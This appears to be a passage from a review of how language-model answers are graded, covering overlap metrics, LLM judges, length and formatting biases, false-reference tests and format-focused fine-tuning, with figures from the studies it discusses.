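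To choose between the two kinds of label, three people marked 200 of Mistral's answers to Natural Questions. The judge agreed with them far better than ROUGE-L did (0.72 against 0.14 on the paper's agreement measure). Both methods caught about 96% of the answers that people considered wrong, but people agreed with only 40% of ROUGE-L's "wrong" labels, compared with 74% of the judge's. However, the researchers had chosen the sample to include many answers on which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed. The figures therefore show that the judge was usually right when the two disagreed, but they don't estimate either method's error rate on ordinary answers, where the two would agree more often.

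Changing the labels lowered every detector's result for Mistral on Natural Questions:

| Detector | AUROC with ROUGE-L labels | AUROC with judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 |

Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words. Semantic entropy, which measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning, moved from fourth place to first. A researcher choosing a detector from the first column would have picked effective rank, a measure of the variety in the model's internal representations.

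The paper's headline figure is a 45.9% fall for perplexity, calculated by dividing the drop of 0.268 by the lower value, 0.584. Dividing by the starting value of 0.852, as is usual for a percentage fall, gives 31.5%. Neither percentage accounts for chance level, which is 0.5. Perplexity's advantage over chance fell from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of about three quarters. The falls for Llama were much smaller, and three of the six detectors did slightly better on average with the judge's labels. The size of the problem therefore depends heavily on which model's answers the detectors are checking.

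Answer length explains much of the difference. Eigenscore and effective rank correlated strongly with length for both models (0.76 to 0.89), and ROUGE-L tends to label long answers as incorrect. A detector that responds to length can therefore predict ROUGE-L's labels without identifying false statements.

Janiak and colleagues demonstrated the mechanism by repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers, which added no new claims. Measured against ROUGE-L labels, AUROC on Natural Questions rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and to 0.964 after four. Repetition can change the labels of correct answers. For example, if the reference is one word, an answer consisting of that word alone scores 1 and a five-word sentence containing it scores 0.33, so both pass the 0.3 cut-off. After one repetition, the short answer scores 0.67 and still passes, but the sentence scores 0.18 and is labelled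 a hallucination. The labels now separate short answers from long ones, which a length-sensitive detector can do more easily.

The link between length and error was not purely an artefact, though. When the researchers used the judge's labels and gave the models five examples, wrong answers still tended to be longer than right ones. The average length of ten sampled answers gave an AUROC of 0.71 for Mistral, better than perplexity (0.64) and close to semantic entropy (0.73). In another experiment, a model's accuracy was 70% when it was asked for concise answers and 60% when it was asked for long ones. Longer answers offer more opportunities for error, but the judge that marked them may also have been stricter with long answers. Human marks on the long and short versions would distinguish these explanations.

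Giving the models examples also narrowed the gap in AUROC between the two kinds of label in most cases. For Llama, the AUROC of effective rank was 16.7% lower with the judge's labels than with ROUGE-L's when the model had no examples, and 4.2% lower when it had five. The gap narrowed less for Mistral, and for one detector, length-normalized entropy, it widened from 6.8% to 12.5%. Janiak and colleagues suggest that examples bring the format of the answers closer to that of the references, so some apparent gains from examples may reflect format and not better detection. The 64 examples given to InstructGPT had a similar effect on its exact-match score.

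### Shared length bias

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, explained more generally when bad labels produce a misleading ranking. They studied uncertainty methods, which estimate how likely a model's answer is to be wrong and are also evaluated with AUROC. They distinguished labelling errors that are correlated with a method's uncertainty scores from errors that are not.

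Unrelated errors do limited damage. Suppose a share *a* of the answers labelled right are truly right, and a share *b* of those labelled wrong are truly wrong. If mislabelling has nothing to do with the uncertainty score among answers of the same true correctness, then

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (*a* + *b* − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

This follows from pairs that contain one answer from each labelled group. Both labels are correct in a share *ab* of these pairs, and the method orders them correctly with probability equal to its true AUROC. Both labels are wrong in a share (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), so the order is reversed. The remaining pairs have two answers of the same true correctness and contribute 0.5 each. With *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.8, a method with a true AUROC of 0.80 has a measured AUROC of 0.71. Every method's AUROC shrinks towards 0.5 by the same factor, so, apart from chance, the better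 method still scores higher.

The ranking of uncertainty methods can change when labelling errors are correlated with the methods' scores. One common method multiplies the probabilities the model gave each token of its answer. Every factor is at most 1, so longer answers tend to get a lower probability and therefore a higher uncertainty. ROUGE-L also tends to mark longer answers wrong. When a long answer is correct but gets a high uncertainty and is marked wrong, AUROC counts the agreement as a success. A method without this length bias gets no such benefit, even if it is better at finding errors.

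Santilli and colleagues checked this with eight uncertainty methods, four models, four datasets and seven ways of labelling answers. They included answer length as a baseline, although it isn't designed to measure uncertainty. Length did about as well as the real methods when answers were labelled by word overlap or by similarity between text representations, but came last when language models judged the answers. That result is hard to explain unless the overlap and similarity measures give shorter answers higher scores.

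It also differs from Janiak and colleagues' finding that length stays competitive with a judge's labels. The two teams used different prompts and models, and length would be a real warning sign for a model that elaborates more when it is unsure. Researchers therefore need reliable labels for the answers they are studying to tell whether length is a useful signal.

For their own labels, Santilli and colleagues had four people mark each of 450 answers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was about 0.85 between people, and 0.80 to 0.85 between people and a prompted language-model judge. Between people and ROUGE-L, it was only about 0.2 with a cut-off of 0.3, and 0 with a cut-off of 0.5, which several earlier papers had used. A cut-off that high can give nearly every answer the same label. Lowering it helped,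 but the best value depended on the dataset and how verbose the answers were.

The argument applies to any bias that the uncertainty method and the labelling method share. Santilli and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that vocabulary or writing style might affect both a judge's verdicts and a model's stated confidence. They also warn that using the same model to label answers and estimate uncertainty could produce shared errors, so a judge that agrees well with people in one setup still needs checking in another.

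### Which answers the judge gets wrong

A judge's overall quality may not be enough to show whether it will rank uncertainty methods correctly. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) examined this by collecting human marks for answers to 300 questions, 100 from TriviaQA and 200 from AmbigQA, which includes ambiguous questions. The answers came from four Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. One person marked each answer, and a second person also marked two of the twelve sets, with good agreement.

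The marks show that exact match still rejects most correct answers from more recent general-purpose models. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, exact match had an F1 below 0.3 as a judge of answers. This F1 combines precision and recall in identifying right answers, and is not token F1. If exact match accepts almost no wrong answers, an F1 below 0.3 implies a match rate below 0.18, about the same as for InstructGPT without examples. On the same answers, ROUGE-L was one of the better judges with a cut-off of 0.1, but middling with a cut-off of 0.3. The lower cut-off lets an answer of up to 38 words match a two-word reference. These are small models from 2024, so the results do not show how much exact match would understate the accuracy of today's leading models.

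The researchers then ranked seven uncertainty methods by AUROC, once with human marks and once with each automated judge's marks. Poor judges often reversed the order. For Llama 3.1 8B on ambiguous questions, the best method had an AUROC of 0.79 with human marks. With judges whose F1 was below 0.3, its AUROC fell by 0.37 on average, to worse than chance, and the method ranked near the bottom. For Qwen 2.5 7B on TriviaQA, the method ranked last with human marks was close to first with the poor judges. Good judges, with an F1 above 0.7, mostly kept the best method near the top.

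Ilia and Aziz conclude that judging errors harm the most informative methods most. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because a method ranked first can only move down and one ranked last can only move up. Random errors also lower a high AUROC more than one near 0.5, as the shrinkage formula shows. But random errors would not push a good method's AUROC below 0.5, except by chance in samples of 100 answers. The largest reversals therefore suggest errors correlated with the methods' confidence scores.

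Even among good judges, those with similar F1 scores sometimes ranked the uncertainty methods quite differently. F1 does not show which answers a judge got wrong or how much confidence a method assigned to them. Marking a correct answer wrong unfairly penalises methods that gave it high confidence and rewards those that gave it low confidence. Marking a wrong answer correct has the opposite effect. Two judges can therefore make the same number of each kind of error and still favour different methods, depending on which answers they misjudge. In the paper's plots for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, ROUGE-L's errors seemed to penalise confidence that the model had stated in words more than the errors of two language-model judges did. Because this part of the analysis relies on reading patterns from plots, it is better evidence of how the effect can arise than of how large it is.

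Ilia and Aziz recommend comparing the final ranking under human and automated marks, instead of only checking how often a judge agrees with people. In their setting, a fairly small number of human marks was enough to tell good judges from bad ones. They also surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation, published between 2020 and March 2026 in the main archive for computational linguistics. Overlap scores were used to label correctness in 19 of the papers, and exact or approximate matching was used in 14. Of the 61 papers that used an automated judge of any kind, only 14 did even the simpler check of comparing its verdicts with human ones.

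## Experiments that change the answer or the reference

Real answers differ in length, wording and content all at once, so human re-marking can show that a grader made a mistake without showing why. To look for the cause, researchers can change one thing about an answer and score it again. In some experiments they changed either the fact or the wording and kept the other the same. In others they submitted answers that could be written without understanding the question, or replaced the reference answer.

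### Wrong facts in the reference's words

Early studies of scoring methods mostly measured how well the scores correlated with human marks. Chen and colleagues did this in 2019 and found that overlap scores worked well on the free-form question-answering datasets of the time, but less well on multiple-choice datasets converted to free response. BERTScore correlated no better with human marks than the older methods did.

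A correlation like this depends partly on which wrong answers the models give. If most of them share few words with the reference, they will correctly get low overlap scores. A year later, Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues (2020) addressed this in *MOCHA* by writing 200 minimal pairs. Each pair has a better and a worse answer to the same question, and the two answers share about the same number of words with the reference.

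In one example, the question is how you would describe Taylor, who gave Kendall a raise and a promotion, and the reference is "As someone who appreciates what Kendall does". People rated "Taylor appreciates Kendall" 5 out of 5 and "Kendall appreciates Taylor" 1. Token F1 is 0.40 for both answers because they contain the same three words, while ROUGE-L is 0.40 for the right answer and 0.20 for the wrong one. In another example, the reference is "be angry" and the answers are "Quinn will be mad at Skylar" and "Quinn will not be mad at Skylar". The right answer has the higher F1 (0.25 against 0.22), but only because "not" makes the wrong one a word longer.

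The table shows how often each method gave the better answer the higher score, counting a tie as half. BLEU-1 and METEOR are overlap scores from machine translation. LERC is a neural model that the researchers trained on human marks for other datasets.

| Method | Better answer scored higher |
|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 54% |
| ROUGE-L | 54% |
| METEOR | 58% |
| BERTScore | 66% |
| LERC | 80% |

(The paper prints different averages for ROUGE-L and METEOR, but they don't fit its own results for the four datasets, which give the figures here.)

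The overlap scores were bound to do badly because the pairs were balanced on overlap, so the result shows what these methods cannot detect, but not how often they misjudge real answers. For the models of 2020, the more common problem was that good answers were scored too low. Chen and colleagues looked at the 40 answers on which BLEU-1 and LERC disagreed most. BLEU-1 had scored a correct paraphrase too low in 37 of them, and LERC had scored a wrong answer too high in the other three, once giving "19" full marks where the reference was "18".

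LERC's input included the question and passage as well as the reference and candidate answers, but the question and passage contributed little to its scores. Before an extra round of training on multiple-choice questions, a version given only the two answers correlated with human marks at 0.74, and versions also given the question, or the question and passage, did slightly worse. The researchers suggest that most answers in the data could be marked without the passage. Whatever the reason, a grader's score may not depend on the question even when the question is part of its input.

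Research on summaries has found similar results in longer texts. *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (2025) put factual errors into every sentence of a set of reference summaries by replacing a few words. ROUGE-L and BERTScore hardly fell, while the paper's own fact-checking score fell substantially.

*Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of test to question answering. A language model wrote five versions of each of 100 paragraph-length answers from Natural Questions, starting with a faithful paraphrase and adding more factual errors at each step. In a blind comparison on 20 questions, two evaluators usually saw no clear difference in quality between the model's corruptions and those written by an expert.

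One of the questions asks which country the United States won its independence from. In the most corrupted version of the paraphrase, Independence Day is an "unofficial event", the date is wrong and the colonies escape "Spanish rule". Excluding articles, 13 of its 66 words differ from the original paraphrase, so its token F1 against that paraphrase is 53/66, or 0.80. Changing only "British" to "Spanish" would give an F1 of 0.98, even though that word is the answer to the question.

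Gharsallah and colleagues compared LLM judges with pipelines that split the answer and the reference into separate claims, check each claim, and compute an F1 over claims instead of words. They did not test overlap scores. Scores should fall as the errors accumulate, so an ideal grader would have a Kendall's τ of −1 between the level of corruption and the score. The six judges, open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, ranged from −0.70 to −0.86, and the claim-based pipelines ranged from −0.94 to −0.96. Llama 3.3 70B got −0.86 as a judge and −0.94 when it only split the text into claims and a small second model checked them, so the advantage does not come from using a stronger language model.

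But measuring how much error an answer contains is different from judging whether it answers the question correctly. In the independence example, the first three corrupted versions still say "British rule". A judge that gave them nearly full marks would be right if the benchmark only tested whether the answer named the right country. A pipeline that weights claims equally has the opposite weakness. If an answer makes ten claims and only the crucial one is wrong, its claim-level F1 can still be 0.9. This is the same problem as in the treaty example, but with claims instead of words.

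These judges are also old by now, since the experiments were first presented in 2025 and have not changed. The LLM judges tested in 2024 on FBI, an earlier benchmark that Gharsallah and colleagues describe, are old too. On average, they missed more than half of the deliberate drops in quality, although they did better when given a reference.

### Right facts in other words

Overlap scores can also be low for correct answers that are worded differently from the reference. MOCHA includes a question about the doors in a story, with the one-word reference "soundproofed". A model answered in a full sentence that they were heavily soundproofed so that the accused could not hear what was behind them. People gave this answer 5 out of 5, but its ROUGE-L was 0.15. For another question, "thankful" got a BLEU-1 of 0 against the reference "grateful".

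Methods that check facts depend less on shared words, but rewording still changes their scores. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) reworded summaries without changing their facts and found that every metric it tested was at least somewhat sensitive to the rewording. One metric consistently failed on summaries with logically equivalent negations, which are rewordings like "not closed" for "open". These metrics compare a summary with its source document, so the changes in score may differ in size when an answer is compared with a reference answer.

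Added words can also raise a score without adding any facts, even when the metric tracks real errors closely. According to Gharsallah and colleagues, earlier work found that empty sentences with phrases such as "the document discusses" can inflate the scores that specialised fact-checking models give, while prompted LLMs are comparatively robust. Their own experiment did not include changes that preserve the facts, which they acknowledge as a gap.

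Whether such shifts distort a comparison depends on what they favor. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) studied multiple-choice questions, where the evaluator can measure the probability the model assigns to each option. Paraphrasing the options and taking the best variant raised the probability of right and wrong options by nearly the same amount. On an easy science benchmark in English, for example, the average rise in log-likelihood for a one-billion-parameter model was 1.50 for right options and 1.79 for wrong ones, and accuracy fell slightly. On a harder benchmark in Spanish, right options gained more than wrong ones, and accuracy rose.

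A model can be quite sensitive to phrasing on individual questions without much change in its overall score. The effects cancel here because the right and wrong options for a question change style together. They need not cancel when two systems write free-form answers in different styles and only one style resembles the references.

Keeping the fact fixed is also harder than it sounds, because the wording is part of what makes some answers correct. One paraphrase in the same study changed "wind direction and amount of erosion" to "how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows". The meaning is the same, but the question had asked for two terms used to describe weather, and both annotators objected that the new version no longer supplied terms.

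### Answers that take no understanding

A scoring method that measures understanding should place answers produced without any near the bottom. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) tested this on ELI5, a collection of Reddit explanations, using two trivial strategies. One copied the question repeatedly, and the other returned a random answer from the training set. Both could get a higher ROUGE-L than RAG, a 2020 system that looked up Wikipedia passages before writing its answer and scored 14.1 out of 100 on the benchmark's test set.

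One of their examples is a question about shielding electronics from solar flares. The random training answer, which called "fast lane/slow lane" a misnomer, was unrelated to the question but got a ROUGE-L of 19.4. The human-written reference, scored the same way, got 18.6. A long, repetitive answer that a model wrote from randomly chosen documents got 24.8.

The random answer is a stronger test than Fan and colleagues' baseline, which uses the stored answer to a similar question and so might well be relevant. A random answer is almost never relevant, so its score comes from common words and the general style of Reddit explanations.

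Krishna and colleagues built the system that topped the public leaderboard when they wrote the paper, with a ROUGE-L of about 23. It outscored the human-written answers, yet in side-by-side comparisons people preferred the human answer in about 70% of ratings and the system's in about 15%. The researchers then gave the system random Wikipedia paragraphs instead of relevant ones. ROUGE-L fell from 24.4 to 24.2 on the questions used for this test, and people had no clear preference between the answers generated with relevant paragraphs and those generated with random ones.

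The model could still have learned the content of many answers during training, because at least 81% of the validation questions had a paraphrase in the training data. The random paragraphs show that it was not using the documents. The irrelevant answers are better evidence about the metric, because memorizing the training set cannot make an answer to an unrelated question correct.

Jafari, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2026) report copying baselines for three benchmarks in *Nash Equilibrium Text*, which tests a new way to generate text. To describe how much of each reference answer already appears in the text the model receives, they computed the token F1 for submitting the entire source text as the answer and for submitting only the sentence that scores highest against the reference.

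| | CLAPNQ | PubMedQA | CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reference length in words | 51.7 | 39.1 | 5.6 |
| Reference words found in the source | 97.6% | 60.0% | 99.1% |
| F1 of the whole source | 50.7 | 18.4 | 4.9 |
| F1 of the best single sentence | 67.6 | 34.7 | 45.0 |
| F1 of the best model without fine-tuning | 38.0 | 25.0 | 61.8 |

CLAPNQ requires a paragraph based on a Wikipedia passage. In PubMedQA, the model gets a medical abstract without its conclusion, and the conclusion is the reference. CoQA consists of conversations about a passage, and the researchers kept only its questions with longer answers.

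Copying the whole passage scores 50.7 on CLAPNQ because the average passage has 171 words and contains almost every word of a 52-word reference. Recall is then close to 1 and precision is about 0.30, which gives an F1 of about 0.46. The reported average is a little higher because the lengths vary and some questions have several references. Copying fails on CoQA, where the passage has 267 words and the answer only five or six, so precision is very low. A recall-only score would not penalise the extra length, so copying the passage would get almost full marks on both benchmarks.

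On CLAPNQ, the whole passage outscored every model that hadn't been fine-tuned. But these were small or older models, with at most 8 billion parameters, and they weren't trained to follow instructions. The researchers also told each model exactly how long the reference was and made it fill that length, while the copied text kept its natural length. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how today's leading models would do against copying. The score of 67.6 shows how much credit is available for copying the right sentence without rewording or combining anything. No real system could get that score by this method, because picking the sentence requires the reference.

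A copied passage usually contains the answer, so it isn't wrong, but it doesn't show that the system found the answer. PubMedQA comes closer to testing for undeserved credit, because the source text omits the conclusion that the model is supposed to supply. Copying the abstract still scores 18.4, about three quarters of the best model's score.

Jafari and colleagues also print some of their system's CLAPNQ answers, and these include real errors. Asked where one would find a composite cone volcano, the system took most of its wording from the passage but replaced "stratovolcanoes" with "shield volcanoes", a different type. This answer got an F1 of 39.0, slightly above the system's average. A correct statement that the America's Cup is the oldest international sporting trophy, followed by an unfinished sentence, got 42.9. Asked who takes photos of planes in the air, the system repeated the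 question and part of its instructions, and got 23.1. The printed answers are ten examples out of 300, mostly chosen to cover the range of scores, so they cannot show how common such errors are.

### Judges with a false reference

LLM judges might avoid these problems, because they can recognise a paraphrase and may know the answer themselves. But a judge that knows the answer may mark against its own knowledge instead of the reference, and it is hard to tell which it is doing when the reference is true. *Judging Against the Reference* separated the two kinds of marking by replacing the reference with a false one and instructing the judge to mark by it.

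The researchers drew 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open, PopQA and the science dataset SciQ, and 452 from FreshQA, which includes facts that change over time. For each question, they made a false reference in one of two ways. A random swap uses another answer of the same type from the same dataset, so a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* might get the reference "Bing Russell" instead of "Shere Khan". A plausible swap uses a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5, such as "glaciers" instead of "volcanoes" for a question about what Iceland is made of. GPT-4o then wrote a one-sentence answer to match the true reference and another to match the false one.

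Each judge marked both answers against both references. An answer counts as correct if it matches whichever reference the judge was given, even if that reference is false. With the match rate *c* and the false-match rate *f* counted by that standard, accuracy under a given reference is

ACC = (*c* + 1 − *f*) / 2

and the accuracy gap is the difference between the two conditions:

gap = ACC(true reference) − ACC(false reference)

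A gap near zero means the judge follows the reference equally well in both cases. For comparison, a judge that rejected everything would have an accuracy of 50%.

The paper tested 13 judges. These are the results for four of them on SciQ with random swaps:

| Judge | Accuracy, true reference | Accuracy, false reference | Accepts the matching false answer | Accepts the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
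| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 30.3% | 57.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 14.7% | 16.1% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 8.2% |

(The last two columns are for the false reference.)

GPT-4o fell by 48.7 points and GPT-5 by only 2.3. With the false reference, GPT-4o accepted matching and non-matching answers at almost the same rate, so its verdicts gave practically no information about whether an answer agreed with the reference. Llama accepted the true answer more often than the one that matched the false reference, so its verdicts tended to disagree with the reference.

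The paper attributes the gap to judges overriding references that contradict what they learned in training, and several of its results support this. The gap almost vanished when the replacement reference was an answer the judge itself had given. It was larger when the false reference named a famous person than an obscure one, and larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly. With random swaps on SciQ, asking GPT-4o to reason step by step increased its gap from 48.7 to 66.2. In the reasoning that the researchers inspected, the model identified the reference as wrong and marked the matching answer wrong as well. An explicit instruction to use only the reference reduced the gap to 34.1.

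A random swap is an odd test, though, because a human marker who saw "Bing Russell" listed as Mowgli's enemy might also suspect a clerical error. Mistakes in real benchmarks are more likely to resemble the plausible swaps, where the gap on SciQ was 22.0 points for GPT-4o and 1.3 for GPT-5.

The paper concludes that the weakness does not go away as models get larger, and its figures support this for size alone. Training to reason before answering seems to matter more, at least for larger models. On SciQ with random swaps, the reasoning version of Qwen3 30B had a gap of 13.8 points, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version. For Qwen3 4B, the gaps were much closer, at 40.0 and 44.3 points respectively. The newest judge in the study, GPT-5, dates from August 2025.

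If a model has learned a benchmark's references so well that it reproduces their mistakes, a judge that follows the reference as instructed will reward those mistakes. On SciQ with plausible swaps, GPT-5 accepted 99.8% of the answers that matched the false reference. GPT-4o accepted 60.5%, so it used its own knowledge to reject some answers that didn't deserve credit.

But GPT-4o accepted the better-informed model's true answer only 6.3% of the time, presumably because the answer contradicted the reference. In most of the cases where GPT-4o ignored the reference, both models would have been marked wrong. Once a judge departs from the reference at all, the score depends partly on what the judge knows, so two laboratories that use different judges are no longer applying the same answer key. Using a panel of judges won't necessarily help. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*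 points out that averaging cannot remove an error that the judges share.

### Preference for formatting

An answer's formatting can also affect a judge's verdict. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, April 2026) compared five judges on pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, the markup for headings, bold type and bulleted lists. The correct verdict was a tie, but the judges could also pick either answer. The bias score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for plain prose, averaged over both orders of presentation.

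| Judge | Bias towards markdown |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 |

Markdown can make a text easier to read, so some preference for it might be reasonable. To check, Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs, and they chose markdown 57% of the time on average. Four of the model judges chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs, and GPT-4o in 53%. Two annotators are too few to estimate the human rate precisely, but the gap between them and the most biased models is large. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the bias without removing it, from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude.

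The judges saw no reference in these comparisons, so they favoured a general style rather than the reference's wording. That style could help the same models on any benchmark, whereas the style favoured by a preference for reference wording would change with the benchmark, from a bare name on NQ-Open to a paragraph of advice for patients on MedQuAD. A judge choosing between two equally good answers also has only style to go on, while a judge deciding whether an answer agrees with a reference has a fact to check. A strong preference in the first task may therefore have little effect on the second.

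### Wrong answers that resemble the reference

No published experiment appears to test directly whether LLM judges favour wrong answers because they are worded like the reference. Such an experiment would have to keep the error fixed and vary only how closely the wording of the rest of the answer follows the reference.

The closest evidence comes from the other half of *Judging Against the Reference*, where judges graded the false answers against the true reference. The table shows how many of these answers they accepted on SciQ.

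| Judge | Random wrong answers accepted | Plausible wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.5% | 53.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 14.5% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3 30B | 2.6% | 16.5% |
| GPT-4o | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 | 4.8% | 1.1% |

The three open models were much more likely to accept a believable wrong answer than an absurd one, while the two OpenAI models rejected nearly all of both. The researchers generated the sentences around both kinds of answer in the same way, so the comparison shows that some judges are lenient towards near misses in meaning. It does not show whether shared wording would make them more lenient still.

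Work on search engines gives some reason to think that matching the reference answer's wording might raise a score. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) had open models rate how relevant a passage was to a query, and found that lexical cues strongly influenced the ratings, especially direct repetition of the query's words. The experiment did not use reference answers, though, and relevant passages often do repeat the query. In the study of exam marking, by contrast, a memorised phrase had almost no effect on an LLM-based system, but that phrase was a general formula and not the wording of a particular reference.

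The treaty example would make a suitable test case. A judge could mark two answers with the same wrong year, "The treaty was signed in Paris in 1957", which otherwise copies the reference, and "They put their names to it in 1957", which uses different words. If the judge accepted the first version more often over many such pairs, that would suggest that matching the reference's wording raises acceptance. The pairs would also need to include questions whose answers the judge does not know, because a judge that already knows the year has less need of the reference.

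## Experiments that change how a model phrases its answers

Researchers can also change the model instead of the answers, by training it on the kind of answer a benchmark expects and then testing it again. The score usually goes up, and in the score formula the gain could come from the match rate *c*, the accuracy *q*, or both.

A rise in *q* does not necessarily mean that the model has gained knowledge, because task familiarity includes more than wording. In some benchmarks the model must choose a letter from a list of options, and in others it must break a problem into steps. A model that has practised these skills may get more answers right with the knowledge it already had.

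Developers can change how a model phrases its answers by putting instructions or examples in the prompt, or by fine-tuning it (training it further) on the benchmark's training set or a stronger model's outputs. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many responses and a program rewards those with the right answer in the required format.

### Instructions in the prompt

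Unlike the other methods, a new prompt does not alter the model's stored knowledge, so any gain is easier to interpret. For instance, adding 64 examples to InstructGPT's prompt raised its exact-match score far more than its accuracy.

In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) used instructions instead of examples. They wrote two prompts for each task and ran both on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, at medium and high reasoning settings. One prompt resembled an exam, with headings from a marking scheme and a request to show the working. The other was casual and asked only for the answer.

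In one set of 19 tasks, the model had to repair code and return it in a single marked block with nothing outside it. At the high setting, the exam-style prompt raised the share of correctly formatted responses by 26 percentage points (five tasks). A program also checked for the expected repair by searching each response for text patterns. The share of responses that passed this check did not change, and only one more response passed both checks.

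On arithmetic, with 50 runs per condition, the exam-style prompt raised accuracy by 2 points at medium reasoning and 12 points at high reasoning. The share of responses that gave only the answer fell by 42 and 40 points, respectively. The prompt had asked for the working, so this fall is hardly a failure, but a grader that accepted only a bare number would have scored the more accurate responses lower. The 12-point gain amounts to six answers out of 50, and the study covers one model, so it is weak evidence about how much such prompts affect accuracy in general.

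### Imitating a stronger model

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this claim with models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. The broad training set consisted of ChatGPT conversations and answers that people had posted online. A narrower set had about 6,000 short factual questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of Natural Questions.

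Broad imitation training changed the models' style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA model did so 13% of the time, and the model with the most imitation training did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT had a list in 83% of these cases. With imitation training, the correlation between the length of the model's answers and the length of ChatGPT's rose from −0.11 to 0.62. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. One of its answers, about a machine-learning method, copied the layout of ChatGPT's reply (an overview, a list and a summary), but the content was wrong throughout.

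Exact match on Natural Questions moved in opposite directions with the two training sets:

| Model | No imitation | Broad imitation | Short questions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Gudibande and colleagues took these results as evidence that broad imitation does not improve factual knowledge but that narrow imitation can bring a model much closer to ChatGPT on a specific task.

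But exact match also depends on style. Broad imitation taught the models to write like a chatbot, while the narrow set taught them to answer in a few words. If the 7B model's accuracy had stayed the same and exact match accepted no wrong answers, a 41% fall in its match rate would explain the drop from 17 to 10, and a 29% rise would explain the gain from 17 to 22. InstructGPT's match rate changed by more than that with 64 examples. The paper says in one place that the test included three examples and in another that it included none. Examples would have reduced the mismatch in format.

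Results on two other benchmarks are better evidence that broad imitation added little knowledge, because neither benchmark compares the phrasing of an answer with a reference. Imitation did not improve scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, or on HumanEval, which runs the code a model writes.

### Formatting errors and reasoning errors

Gudibande and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning mostly helps a model use knowledge it already has. Under a stronger version of this idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis, models learn almost everything in pre-training (the initial training on a huge body of text), and later training teaches style and format from a small number of examples.

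Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the hypothesis by counting different kinds of error as the amount of training data grew. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 100, 1,000 or all 7,500 training examples from GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. GPT-4o then checked each wrong response for formatting, reasoning and arithmetic errors, and could mark more than one kind per response. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling. The pattern was similar on questions that require combining several facts.

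The paper also reports that total errors correlated more strongly with reasoning errors than with formatting errors (r² of 0.98 against 0.93 on maths). That comparison adds little if it rests on the four training sizes shown (including no training), because any two counts that mostly fall together will correlate strongly. The levelling-off is more informative, as it suggests that format explains much of the gain from the first hundred examples but little of the gain after that.

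A model could still make fewer reasoning errors because it is familiar with the task. The training answers split each problem into smaller questions, and a model may learn to apply this method consistently without becoming able to solve anything new. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for this, writing that fine-tuned models may have improved their reasoning or learned to apply it better.

Another of their experiments shows a gain that cannot have come from facts in the training data. They wrote 100 questions about news events after March 2023, when the model's pre-training data ended. Fine-tuning the model on older multi-step questions, before teaching it anything about these events, raised its accuracy from 8% to 32%, and from 12% to 27% on versions that needed an extra step. Better guesses and a more suitable answer format could both have contributed, and the experiment does not separate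 their effects.

Training on a benchmark's format can raise a model's accuracy but make a judge less likely to prefer its responses. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on 1,000 varied chatbot-style examples and another on 1,000 GSM8K examples. The chatbot-style model answered 14.7% of the GSM8K test questions correctly, and the maths-trained model answered 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their responses, it preferred the chatbot-style model's in 84.4% of cases and the maths-trained model's in 0.24%. On the questions that combine facts, GPT-4o usually preferred the more accurate model.

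### Matching the format of training and test

The best prompt format for a test also depends on how much training the model has had. In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) fine-tuned copies of the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo taken from different points in its pre-training. They tested the copies with the prompt format used in fine-tuning, with a plain instruction, and with bare inputs and outputs. Early copies did best with the fine-tuning format. Later copies did about as well with a plain instruction, presumably because further pre-training had made them better at following instructions.

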